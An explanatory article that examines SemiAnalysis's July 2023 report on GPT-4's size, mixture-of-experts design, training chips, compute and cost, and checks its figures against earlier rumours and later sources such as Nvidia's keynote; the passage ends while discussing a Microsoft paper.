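# SemiAnalysis's July 2023 report on GPT-4's architecture, compute and training cost

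## What was known about GPT-4 before the report, January to July 2023

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023 without disclosing its size or training cost. On 10 July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a small research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, published a paywalled report on both, Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023). According to the report, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at a cost of about $63 million. Some of these details had already circulated for months, in print or as industry gossip.

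### Parameters, experts and GPU-hours

A language model is a very long calculation. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel said a token is about four letters in an interview with Semafor a few weeks after the report. The model predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to predict the next.

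In a dense model, every parameter is used in every one of those runs. GPT-4's 2020 predecessor, GPT-3, was a dense model with 175 billion parameters. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, also called sparse, splits much of the network into parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the model takes up, while the number of active parameters, those that a single token passes through, determines how much arithmetic each token requires. For example, a model with 16 experts of 10 billion parameters each, plus 5 billion parameters that all tokens share, has 165 billion in total. If each token goes through two experts, only 25 billion are active. Patel told Semafor that one expert might be good at prepositions and another at wildlife, but said this was an oversimplification.

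A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP, single additions or multiplications, used to train it. There are two ways to estimate it. One is to multiply the model's active parameters by its training tokens and then by about six, the usual rule of thumb. The other is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. If a source gives both sets of numbers, a reader can check one estimate against the other.

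Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and whole clusters stop when they crash. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall*, put the ceiling for training large language models on A100s at about 60%, and gave 46.2% for PaLM, which Google trained on its own chips. Cloud companies rent out chips by the GPU-hour, which is one chip running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. Patel's baseline price in January 2023, from a survey of startups and larger companies, was about $1.50 per A100 hour. Multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly price gives the cost of the final training run only. Patel listed staff, data preparation and recovery from failures among the items this excludes, and called many of them "incredibly costly".

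### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it with human feedback. The company withheld further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. It said it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh those considerations against the scientific value of openness.

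The technical report discusses compute only in relative terms. OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to results from a series of smaller models, where L is a model's final error at predicting text, C is its training compute, and c is a floor that extra compute cannot remove. The smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but the curve still predicted GPT-4's error accurately. OpenAI scaled the chart's horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so the chart does not show how much compute the training used.

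Researchers noticed the omission on the day of release. In a viral thread, *Calling it shut on OpenAI*, Schmidt (2023) quoted the paragraph and complained that a 98-page paper disclosed nothing about its training set. Fortune (2023), after talking to several of the people who built GPT-4, reported that OpenAI was also withholding other details, including the number of chips and the carbon footprint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily a matter of "a competitive environment", the first of the two official reasons.

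OpenAI did disclose that it had spent eight months on safety research and related work before launch. Alan D. Thompson (2023), who writes a newsletter on AI, inferred from this that training ended in August 2022.

### Rumours about size

The first press figure for GPT-4's size appeared ten days after the release. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023), an account of how Musk broke with the company, gives GPT-4 a trillion parameters in a single sentence. The article drew on eight people familiar with the inside story, but that sentence gives no source, and OpenAI declined to comment on the article. Thompson's page on GPT-4 later quoted the line about the eight people and the line about the trillion parameters as a single passage, which makes the figure look better sourced than it was.

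George Hotz, who founded the self-driving company Comma.ai and first became famous for hacking the iPhone, made a more specific claim on the podcast Latent Space on 20 June. He said first that he knew some rough numbers on the weights but less about how OpenAI had trained the model. When a host suggested a trillion parameters, Hotz answered that GPT-4 had 220 billion "in each head" and was an eight-way mixture model. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, the total that the press then printed. He added that the model did "16 inferences" but did not explain what that meant. In his view, labs build mixture models when they are out of ideas, and companies keep secrets when what they have is "not that cool".

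Hotz named no source. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning framework PyTorch who worked at Meta, supported his claim the same day. In a tweet reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), Chintala wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were passing this kind of information around but didn't want to say it aloud. This is weak corroboration, since he and Hotz may have heard it from the same person. Their accounts also differ slightly, as Hotz said OpenAI trained the same model eight times, while Chintala said the experts learned from different mixes of data and tasks. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, adds that Mikhail Parakhin, who led AI work on Microsoft's Bing, had hinted at the design the day before but never explicitly confirmed it. None of the three worked at OpenAI, but Parakhin was the best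 placed to know because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner.

The total of 1.76 trillion parameters is also uncertain because it comes from adding up eight complete, separate models. In most MoE designs, the experts share part of the network, so this sum would count the shared part several times. The July report gave nearly the same total, but with 16 experts instead of eight.

### The 25,000 chips

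The hardware figures have an odder history. In a forum discussion shortly after GPT-4's release, one commenter set out to estimate the training compute from what had already leaked. The commenter took 25,000 A100s from what the comment called a JP Morgan note, rounded the chip's peak speed to 300 trillion FLOP per second, and assumed 50% utilisation over 90 days:

25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

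The commenter put this at almost ten times the compute of PaLM. The weakest assumption was the 90-day training run. The commenter had reasoned that OpenAI first trained GPT-3.5 on the same machine and finished GPT-4 in August 2022, which left three or four months. Another reader objected that GPT-3.5 was already available in March 2022, so GPT-4 could have trained for five months or more. A six-month run would double the estimate. A further reply calculated that a compute-optimal dense model on that compute budget would have about 500 billion parameters and train on 10 trillion tokens.

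Someone who asked for the JP Morgan note was given a link that led to a Morgan Stanley note instead. Boughedda (2023), in *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity*, had reported on that note on 10 February, more than a month before GPT-4 came out. The bank's analysts wrote: "We think that GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs". They valued the hardware at about $225 million, or $9,000 a chip. The figure was thus a stock analyst's estimate about a successor model, and it described a cluster six months after GPT-4 had finished training. In a separate discussion, another forum commenter took the note to imply that most of those chips had earlier been used for GPT-4. The commenter thought it quite possible that the GPT-4 run had used more than 15,000, a number between the 10,000 GPUs of the machine Microsoft announced for OpenAI in 2020 and the 25,000 of early 2023.

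The figure of 25,000 was reasonable as an order of magnitude. TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer from tens of thousands of A100s, and that a Microsoft executive put the cost above several hundred million dollars. "Tens of thousands" is too imprecise to confirm the specific number.

The report's chip count, and a training time very close to the one it gave, had thus been public since the spring. SemiAnalysis may well have had better grounds for its figures than a bank's guess about GPT-5. But it may also have repeated the earlier estimate, so the match between the two was not reliable confirmation.

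### SemiAnalysis and its sources

Dylan Patel started SemiAnalysis as a blog in 2020. By July 2023 it had five analysts across Asia, Europe and the United States, according to Semafor, and it has since grown to about 90 people. It sells research to institutional clients and subscriptions to its newsletter, whose articles often have a free opening and a paid remainder. In a 2026 profile, The Information described Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he said he went to more than 40 conferences a year, from the machine-learning meeting NeurIPS to a chemicals gathering in Japan, where he learned from people he met which companies supply which others, and at what price, when he couldn't find this in public documents. A firm that works this way could plausibly learn details of GPT-4, and it also has a commercial reason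 to publish numbers that nobody else has.

SemiAnalysis had written about GPT-4 before its public release. Patel's *The AI Brick Wall*, published on 24 January 2023, argued that dense models would soon reach a size that nobody could afford to train. The argument relies on Google DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which found that developers with a fixed compute budget get better results by training a smaller model on more data than had been usual. Under this rule, training data grows in proportion to parameters, so a model ten times larger needs about a hundred times the compute. Patel estimated that training a dense model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million and take about three months on 100,000 A100s. A model with ten trillion parameters would cost about $30 billion and take more than two years even on a million A100s. The practical limit with the hardware of the time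 was somewhere between those two sizes.

Patel wrote in the subtitle that GPT-4 would break past this wall, but he explained how only to subscribers. In July, Patel and Wong wrote that the January article had already revealed OpenAI's approach at a high level. If so, they knew about the design some five months before Hotz's remarks. By July, however, they had changed their view of what limited large models. They now called training costs "irrelevant" to companies of this size and held that the real constraint was the cost of running a model for users.

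That second argument appears in the free part of the report. A dense model must load all its parameters from memory to produce each token. People read about 250 words a minute, and the fastest read about 1,000. Patel and Wong assumed two tokens per word and converted these speeds to 8 and 33 tokens per second. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer H100 chips cannot load a trillion parameters from memory 33 times a second. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed, on older A100s, for $0.06 per 1,000 tokens. So if the model had more than a trillion parameters, it had to be sparse. The argument doesn't establish that size, because a smaller dense model would also fit the speed and price.

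The report's only description of its sourcing is that Patel and Wong gathered their information "from many sources", which they did not name. They also did not say at that point which numbers people had told them and which they had worked out themselves. Patel later told Semafor that the design came to look logical "as we dissected it", which suggests that there was some of each.

Patel and Wong open the report by arguing that OpenAI kept GPT-4's architecture closed because other companies could copy it, not because of existential risk. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several Chinese firms to match GPT-4 in the near term. Hotz had said much the same in June. The argument is less revealing than it sounds, because OpenAI's own technical report lists competition first among its reasons for withholding details, and Sutskever had called it the main reason.

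### How the paid text got out

About a day after the article appeared behind a paywall, Yam Peleg, a machine-learning engineer, posted a long summary of it, including its figures. Thompson, who preserved the text in an entry of 11 July, describes it as a deleted tweet. Ben's Bites, in *GPT-4 details are leaked*, places it on LinkedIn, and Peleg may have used both. According to Ben's Bites, Peleg took the summary down within hours because of copyright claims, and another newsletter, The Copilot, gives the same reason. Neither says who made the claims, but it was probably SemiAnalysis, which was selling the article. Copyright claims concern an article's wording, so the deletion is not evidence for or against the figures.

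It came too late, because copies of the summary were already circulating. By 11 July a GitHub user, ykk648 (2023), had posted a copy of the article itself under its original title. The same day, The Decoder added the main figures to its June story on Hotz and reported that details had leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. It described them as "confirming" most of what people like Hotz had said. That word is too strong, since one anonymously sourced account was only in rough agreement with another.

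Most people who have since quoted the report probably know it through Peleg's summary or a copy of it, which mixes the article's figures with Peleg's own comments. One comment, labelled as opinion, is that the unexplained part of the training data was a hand-collected set of college textbooks. The Decoder includes the textbooks, as speculation, in its list of key points from SemiAnalysis, without attributing the idea to Peleg.

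OpenAI does not appear to have commented on the report, then or later. The Decoder noted in June that the company had not commented on Hotz's figures either. Its leadership came closest in August 2023, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked "that SemiAnalysis guy" on X for publishing what Altman called Google's internal marketing chart. *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google's New AI Crushes GPT-4*, by Harrison Dupré, reported that Altman was responding to a newer SemiAnalysis article, about the computing power behind Google's Gemini.

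## What the report of July 2023 claimed, and whether its numbers agree

The free part of the report stops just before the section on GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders know the report's main figures only from copies of the paid part. In that part, Patel and Wong state some claims more confidently than others. They "believe" that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, "hear" how OpenAI divided the model among its chips, and call OpenAI's way of choosing experts "allegedly quite simple". They state the number of experts, training tokens and chips without any such qualifier, and they don't explain the difference.

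### Parameters

The report describes a model with 120 layers and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each. Another 55 billion or so parameters are for attention, which relates the tokens of a text to one another. Each token uses all the attention parameters and two of the experts.

Total: 16 × 111 + 55 = 1,831 billion

Active: 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion

These match the stated totals of about 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. The report may also be compatible with Hotz's remarks in June. Two experts of 111 billion parameters have 222 billion together, almost exactly the 220 billion that Hotz put "in each head". Hotz or his source may have counted the two experts that each token uses as one, which would turn 16 experts into eight and leave the total unchanged. This is a guess, but if it is right, the two accounts may well come from the same information.

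Patel and Wong gave the compute per token as 560 "TFLOPs", which is a thousand times too high. A model needs about two FLOP per active parameter to process a token, according to JAX's programming guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, so 280 billion active parameters require 560 billion FLOP, or 560 gigaFLOP. Their figure of 3,700 for a dense model of the same total size has the same unit error. A reader asked about it in the comments within hours. The error did not carry over to the report's total for training compute, which has the right magnitude.

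### Training compute

That total is 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP, for training on about 13 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives almost the same:

6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.18 × 10^25 FLOP

The second method starts from the hardware. NVIDIA lists a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second for the A100 at 16-bit precision, a number format commonly used for training. In 90 days, 25,000 of them running at peak speed would perform

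25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP

and in 100 days about 6.7 × 10^25. To reach the stated total in that time, OpenAI would have needed a utilisation of 32 to 35%. The report has 32 to 36%.

The figures agree well, but this doesn't independently confirm them, because anyone who has all but one can calculate the last. The utilisation looks like the calculated one. Dividing 2.18 × 10^25 operations by what the chips could do at full speed in 100 and in 90 days gives 32% and 36%, the range in the report. Someone who had seen OpenAI's own measurement would have had no reason to give a range that depends on the uncertain length of the run. That leaves the parameters, tokens, chips and days as the figures that could have come from inside OpenAI. The chip count and a 90-day run had already circulated in the spring, and SemiAnalysis later gave the chip count as 20,000.

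The check would at least have exposed a large error, such as figures that implied 80% utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50%, so the implied value is ordinary. Patel and Wong called it "extremely low". They attributed it to an "absurd" number of failures that required restarts from saved copies, and they suspected that the cluster was really several smaller ones with slow connections between them. If they worked out the utilisation themselves, they were partly explaining their own calculation.

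According to the free part of the report, OpenAI wanted to scale up a hundredfold from GPT-3. Total parameters grew only about tenfold, but training compute grew nearly 70-fold from the roughly 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

### The $63 million

A run of 90 to 100 days on 25,000 chips uses 54 to 60 million GPU-hours. Patel and Wong wrote that if OpenAI's cost was "about $1 per A100 hour", this run alone would cost about $63 million. At exactly $1 per hour, the run would cost $54 to 60 million, and a $63 million run would take 105 days. The difference is small enough that the approximate hourly price could explain it.

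The assumed price matters more. In January, Patel used a baseline of $1.50 an hour, and the same run would cost $81 to 90 million at that price. It would still cost $73 to 82 million at the $1.36 that Patel quoted for a three-year contract on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI was a far larger customer than the companies in Patel's survey, so $1 is possible, but the report gives no source for it.

The sum also leaves out experiments, failed training runs, data collection, fine-tuning with human feedback, and staff, as Patel and Wong said themselves. It assumes that somebody else has paid for the chips, the network and the data centre and is renting them out. They concluded that the true cost was "much higher". Summaries left out most of this. The Decoder reported training costs of around $63 million but mentioned neither the assumed price nor the exclusions.

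### The same run on newer chips

According to the report, a company could have repeated the training by July 2023 on about 8,192 H100s in about 55 days for $21.5 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. These figures agree, since the run comes to about 10.8 million GPU-hours. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* lists the chip's 16-bit peak as about 989 trillion FLOP per second, so finishing in 55 days would require about 56% utilisation.

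Later benchmarks from SemiAnalysis suggest that a training run was unlikely to reach 56% utilization on 8,192 H100s in mid-2023. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that 128 H100s training a dense model of GPT-3's size at 16-bit precision reached 34% with the software of January 2024 and 54% with that of December 2024. Meta reached 41% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s. Reaching 56% would have been even less likely with a mixture-of-experts model, which is harder to run efficiently. At 34%, the run would have taken about 90 days and cost about $35 million.

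The claim could hold if the run used 8-bit precision, which doubles the chip's peak speed. The run would then need only 28% utilisation, and Patel and Nishball gave a figure of 29.5% for January 2024. However, Patel and Wong did not specify a precision, and training a model of this size in 8-bit arithmetic without harming it would itself have been a major achievement. The comparison also exaggerates the saving from better hardware. At equal utilisation, an H100 does 3.2 times the work of an A100 at an assumed price twice as high, which cuts the cost by a bit over a third, but the report's figures imply a cut of two thirds.

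### How OpenAI divided the model among its chips

No single chip can hold 1.8 trillion parameters, so according to the report, OpenAI split the model in two ways. Under tensor parallelism, the eight chips in a server share the arithmetic of each layer. Under pipeline parallelism, each server holds a different group of consecutive layers, and Patel and Wong "hear" that there were 15 such stages. The 120 layers divide evenly into 15 groups of eight layers, and one copy of the model occupies 8 × 15 = 120 chips. At 16-bit precision each parameter takes two bytes, so 1.8 trillion parameters need 3.6 terabytes, or 30 gigabytes per chip, which matches the report's figure. The whole cluster would hold about 208 copies, each training on different data.

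Patel and Wong thought this made sense if many of OpenAI's chips were the 40-gigabyte version of the A100. That is doubtful. During training, a chip must also store a gradient for each parameter, a number that determines how the parameter should change next. At the same precision, the gradients take up another 30 gigabytes. The report says OpenAI "likely" saved memory with a method called ZeRO stage 1, which spreads only the optimiser state (the training algorithm's running records for each parameter) across the copies. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) used it this way at DeepMind in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. Parameters and gradients would still need 60 gigabytes. The layout works on the 80-gigabyte version of the chip, or with one of the more thorough methods that Patel and Wong mentioned as possible.

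Patel and Wong were also puzzled by the 15 stages, because the later servers wait for work at the start of each batch and the earlier ones run out of it at the end. They didn't understand how OpenAI avoided this idle time and supposed that "they just ate the cost". Their other figures allow a rough estimate of it. They put the final batch size at 60 million tokens, or about 288,000 for each of the 208 copies, which is 35 passages of the maximum training length of about 8,000 tokens. If a copy processes one passage at a time, 35 passages take 49 steps to clear 15 stages, and each server is idle for 14 of those steps, or 29% of the time. That is enough to explain much of the low utilisation.

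### Training data and vision

The 13 trillion tokens include repeats. According to Patel and Wong, OpenAI trained on its text data twice and its code four times because it lacked enough high-quality tokens. They did not give the proportions of text and code, so the number of distinct tokens could be anywhere between 3.25 trillion, if everything was code, and 6.5 trillion, if everything was text. To show that such an amount was plausible, they pointed out that RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of web pages, contains about five trillion. The Decoder turned this comparison into a claim that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on RefinedWeb.

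The report gives less detail about the later stages of training. It mentions millions of rows of example instructions and answers from the data company Scale AI and from OpenAI itself. Patel and Wong admitted that they had not found out much about the human feedback data.

GPT-4 can also take images as input. The report attributes this to a separate vision encoder, a network that converts an image into a form the language model can use. Patel and Wong write that they "hear" the design resembles Flamingo, an earlier research model. The 1.8 trillion total does not include the encoder's parameters. After the text-only run, OpenAI trained the combined system on about two trillion more tokens. This data included screenshots of web pages and frames from YouTube videos with automatic transcripts. The stated training compute excludes this stage, which would add about 15% if OpenAI updated all the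 active parameters.

### The claim that GPT-4 needed twice the data

Patel and Wong twice wrote that 13 trillion tokens fell far short of the Chinchilla optimum and that OpenAI would have needed about double that number. The original research, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), does not support this figure. Its results, from training more than 400 dense models, come to about 20 tokens per parameter. The paper projects 5.9 trillion tokens for a model with 280 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion.

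Whether GPT-4 had enough training data depends on which of its parameters are counted. At 20 tokens per parameter, it had more than twice the data it needed for its active parameters. It needed about 36 trillion tokens for its total parameters, nearly three times the 13 trillion it got. Twice 13 trillion is 26 trillion, which would suit a dense model with about 1.3 trillion parameters, but neither GPT-4's active nor its total parameter count matches that figure.

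Later experiments with mixture-of-experts models suggest that the claim may still be right in direction. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, found that at a fixed compute budget, sparser models do best with fewer active parameters and more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same decline in active parameters at five budgets. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is therefore too low for GPT-4's active parameters, but it is uncertain by how much. Training on 26 trillion tokens would be optimal only if the best ratio were 93 tokens per active parameter, more than four times the rule for dense models. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, calculated the best ratio for various numbers of experts. Going from one expert to 16 multiplied it by about 4.5 at a budget of 10^20 FLOP but only by two at 10^22. If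 that trend continued up to GPT-4's budget, which was about two thousand times larger than 10^22 FLOP, 13 trillion tokens would have been ample. Abnar and colleagues found the opposite trend, with sparsity making more of a difference as compute grows. Neither team tested models close to GPT-4's size.

The claim also fits poorly with the free part of the report. There, Patel and Wong argued that developers should train any model they mean to deploy "well past" the Chinchilla optimum, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

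### Why only 16 experts

Patel and Wong noted that researchers had got better results with 64 to 128 experts than with 16. They named no study, but they were probably thinking of Clark and colleagues, who recommended those numbers. Clark and colleagues based their advice on models trained on 130 billion tokens, a hundredth of GPT-4's data, and their experiments also showed that the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models get larger. The report gives two reasons for OpenAI's caution about using more experts. One is that a model with more experts can be harder to train to a good result and may generalise less well across tasks, and OpenAI did not want to take that risk with so large a run.

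The report also explains the choice of 16 experts by the cost of serving users. Loading parameters from memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so operators process many users' requests together as a batch, and one load serves them all. By the report's figures, an H100 balances loading and arithmetic well with a few hundred requests at a time. A mixture-of-experts model splits up the batch, because different tokens go to different experts. According to the report, OpenAI regularly reaches batches of more than 4,000. With two of 16 experts used per token, that leaves about 500 requests for each expert, which is enough. With 128 experts it would leave about 60, and OpenAI would need eight times as many simultaneous users to keep its chips equally busy. This is a sound explanation of why a company might choose 16 experts, but it is harder to know whether OpenAI reasoned this way, since Patel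 and Wong quoted nobody from the company.

SemiAnalysis's "understanding" was that OpenAI served GPT-4 from clusters of 128 A100s, in 16 servers of eight. They wrote that each server held about 130 billion parameters, or less than 30 gigabytes per chip. But at two bytes per parameter, that many parameters would take up 32.5 gigabytes per chip. Dividing 1.83 trillion parameters among 16 servers gives 114 billion per server and about 29 gigabytes per chip, so the 130 billion is probably the mistake. They had also heard from "reliable folks" that OpenAI used a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check, but they were not sure they believed it.

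The last error is in the unit of the inference cost. Patel and Wong estimated that 1,000 tokens cost "$0.0049 cents" to produce on 128 A100s and "$0.0021 cents" on 128 H100s. The unit must be dollars, because the A100 figure is impossible in cents. At $1 per GPU-hour the cluster costs $128 an hour, so it would have to produce about 725,000 tokens a second, which at 560 gigaFLOP per token is ten times the chips' peak speed. In dollars, the A100 figure requires 10% of peak speed, and the H100 figure requires 15% at $2 per GPU-hour. A commenter in the forum discussion *How much AI inference can we do* also thought about 15% plausible for GPT-4 on H100s. At $0.0049, producing 1,000 tokens on A100s would cost about a twelfth of the $0.06 that OpenAI charged. Patel and Wong assumed that OpenAI switched idle servers to other work in quiet hours, and wrote that the estimate would more than double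 if it didn't.

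## Evidence on the figures since publication, 2023 to 2026

Several companies and researchers have published figures since July 2023 that agree with parts of the report, and people often cite them as confirmation. Agreement confirms a figure only if whoever published the later figure could have learned it some other way. Free copies of the report were online within days, so anyone who needed a number for GPT-4 could have taken it from there.

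### Varying answers at temperature zero

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks among them. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer. GPT-4's answers still varied, and by more than those of OpenAI's older models.

In August 2023 Sherman Chann argued in a blog post that GPT-4's answers to the same prompt varied even at temperature zero because the model used a mixture-of-experts design. In many such models, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens from a batch, which can combine requests from many users. Tokens are handled differently when their expert is full, so the answer to one request depends on the others in its batch. Chann's measurements of GPT-4 were new evidence, but the post also cited the SemiAnalysis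 report, so the idea that GPT-4 had experts did not come from the measurements alone.

Later research weakened the argument. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab found that such variation arises mainly because serving software splits up a calculation differently depending on the size of the batch. Computers round the result of each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. Willison (2025), in a note on the lab's work, described the usual explanation, which is that a chip doing many calculations in parallel may not always add in the same order. The batch-size effect occurs in dense models too. The lab's test model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, was a mixture of experts, and its answers became identical once the lab had made the calculations independent of batch size.

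Varying answers are therefore poor evidence of an MoE design. The design could still help explain why GPT-4's answers varied more than its predecessors' did, since a rounding difference can also send a token to a different expert. But this variation is not evidence for any particular number of experts or parameters.

OpenAI released two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. They show that the company uses this design, but they came out three years after GPT-4 was trained, when the design had become common.

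### Inflection's 40 percent

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (7 March 2024) announced a model that, according to the company, reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training FLOP. The company said its older model, Inflection-1, had used about 4% of GPT-4's training FLOP. The announcement gives neither an absolute figure for GPT-4's compute nor a source for these percentages.

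Another of the company's announcements makes a rough estimate possible. In Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), the company put the training compute of the model before Inflection-2.5 at about 10^25 FLOP, on 5,000 H100s. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much, GPT-4 used at least

10^25 ÷ 0.40 = 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 16% above the report's 2.15 × 10^25. The gap is too small to mean much, because 40% of the report's figure is 8.6 × 10^24, which a company could easily round up to 10^25. It is also only an assumption that the newer model used more compute than the older one.

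Inflection had some access to people who might have known. SiliconANGLE's *Inflection AI rolls out new large language model to its Pi chatbot* (2024) lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors behind its funding of more than $1.5 billion, and Inflection thanked Microsoft's cloud division for its help. But for the figure to have come from Microsoft, Microsoft would have had to pass a trade secret of its partner OpenAI to a competitor, which then hinted at it in a product announcement. Inflection more likely used a public estimate. Willison (2024) wrote the day after the announcement that he had not been aware that GPT-4's compute "was public knowledge". Inflection also had a reason to prefer a high estimate for GPT-4, since that made its own model look more efficient.

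### Nvidia's keynote

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the best-known apparent confirmation at the company's developer conference on 18 March 2024. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) reported him as saying that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters. In the transcript posted by Chiang, Huang attributes that size to "the state-of-the-art OpenAI model" and does not name GPT-4 in the passage. AIwire's reading is reasonable, since there was no other obvious candidate.

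Later in the keynote, Huang compared three generations of chips for training a GPT model of this size. He said it had "apparently" taken three to five months on 25,000 chips that the transcript calls "amp", presumably Ampere, the A100's generation. With Hopper, the H100's generation, he said it would take about 8,000 chips, 90 days and 15 megawatts. With the new Blackwell generation, it would take 2,000 chips and four megawatts over the same 90 days.

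Nvidia made OpenAI's chips, so its staff could have known how many there were. Its technical pages also describe the model in more detail than the keynote did. An Nvidia article on running large models uses a "GPT 1.8T MoE model with 16 experts" as its example, and the company measures training speed on "GPT-MoE-1.8T". The report also gave 16 experts, whereas Hotz had said eight. But Nvidia may have taken these details from the report, which came out eight months before the keynote, because it needed a realistic large model to demonstrate its hardware. Huang's use of "apparently" also suggests that the training details were second-hand.

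Some of the keynote's figures differ from the report's. Huang spoke of "several trillion tokens", while the report gives 13 trillion. For training compute, the transcript gives 30 to 50 billion quadrillion operations, or 3 to 5 × 10^25, though ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes only the lower number. Huang said the compute figure came from multiplying parameters by tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, and counting all 1.8 trillion parameters, it corresponds to about 3 to 5 trillion tokens, so the calculation treats the model as dense. The figure, which Huang called "CEO math" and may have simplified for the audience, is not a second estimate of GPT-4's compute.

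The most useful number in Huang's keynote is the estimate of 90 days for training on Hopper chips, because Nvidia had its own measurements of how fast those chips were. Patel and Wong had claimed that about the same number of chips could repeat the training in 55 days. Huang's estimate was more than a month longer, even though Nvidia had an incentive to make its chips look fast. It agrees with the roughly 90 days implied by SemiAnalysis's own later benchmarks.

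### SemiAnalysis's revised chip count

SemiAnalysis later lowered one of its own figures. On 17 June 2024, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, compared with 25,000 A100s in the 2023 report. The article keeps the report's figures of 1.8 trillion parameters and 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP. It mentions the chip count only in passing, to show how much larger the next clusters would be, and does not comment on the difference. It puts the cluster's peak speed at 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP per second, which corresponds to about 20,130 chips, so 20,000 may be a rounded figure.

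At peak speed, the new count of 20,000 A100s would perform 4.9 to 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 to 100 days, so the run needed 40 to 44% utilisation, compared with the report's 32 to 36%. At $1 per GPU-hour, it would have cost $43 to 48 million, about a quarter less than the $63 million that most people quote.

| | Report, July 2023 | Huang, March 2024 | Patel and Nishball, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
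| Parameters | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.8 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.15 × 10^25 | 3 to 5 × 10^25 | 2.15 × 10^25 |
| A100s | 25,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| Duration | 90 to 100 days | 3 to 5 months | 90 to 100 days |
| Implied utilisation | 32 to 36% | about 49% | 40 to 44% |
| Cost at $1 per GPU-hour | $54 to 60 million | $54 to 90 million | $43 to 48 million |

The chip count fell by a fifth, but the total compute stayed the same to three digits. This would make sense if SemiAnalysis calculated the compute from parameters and tokens, which do not depend on the hardware. The lower chip count also undermines part of the original account. Patel and Wong had called the utilisation "extremely low" and blamed an absurd number of failures. By June 2024, Patel and Nishball reported that labs were reaching 40% at 16-bit precision on H100s, so a run at 40 to 44% on A100s needs no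 special explanation. OpenAI may still have had many failures, but the utilisation is no longer evidence of them.

The revision also raises the question of where Huang got the figure of 25,000 in his keynote. It may have come from Nvidia's own knowledge, in which case SemiAnalysis replaced a correct number with a wrong one. It seems more likely that SemiAnalysis had better information by June, in which case Huang was probably repeating a public figure that had circulated since a Morgan Stanley note of February 2023. Nobody has published evidence that would settle this.

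### The 1.76 trillion in a Microsoft paper

In December 2024 Asma Ben Abacha and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Washington published MEDEC, a test of how well language models find and correct errors in clinical notes. The paper gives approximate sizes for the models it tests, including 1.76 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and 200 billion for GPT-4o, a later and cheaper OpenAI model. Because Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, many readers believed the figures had been leaked.

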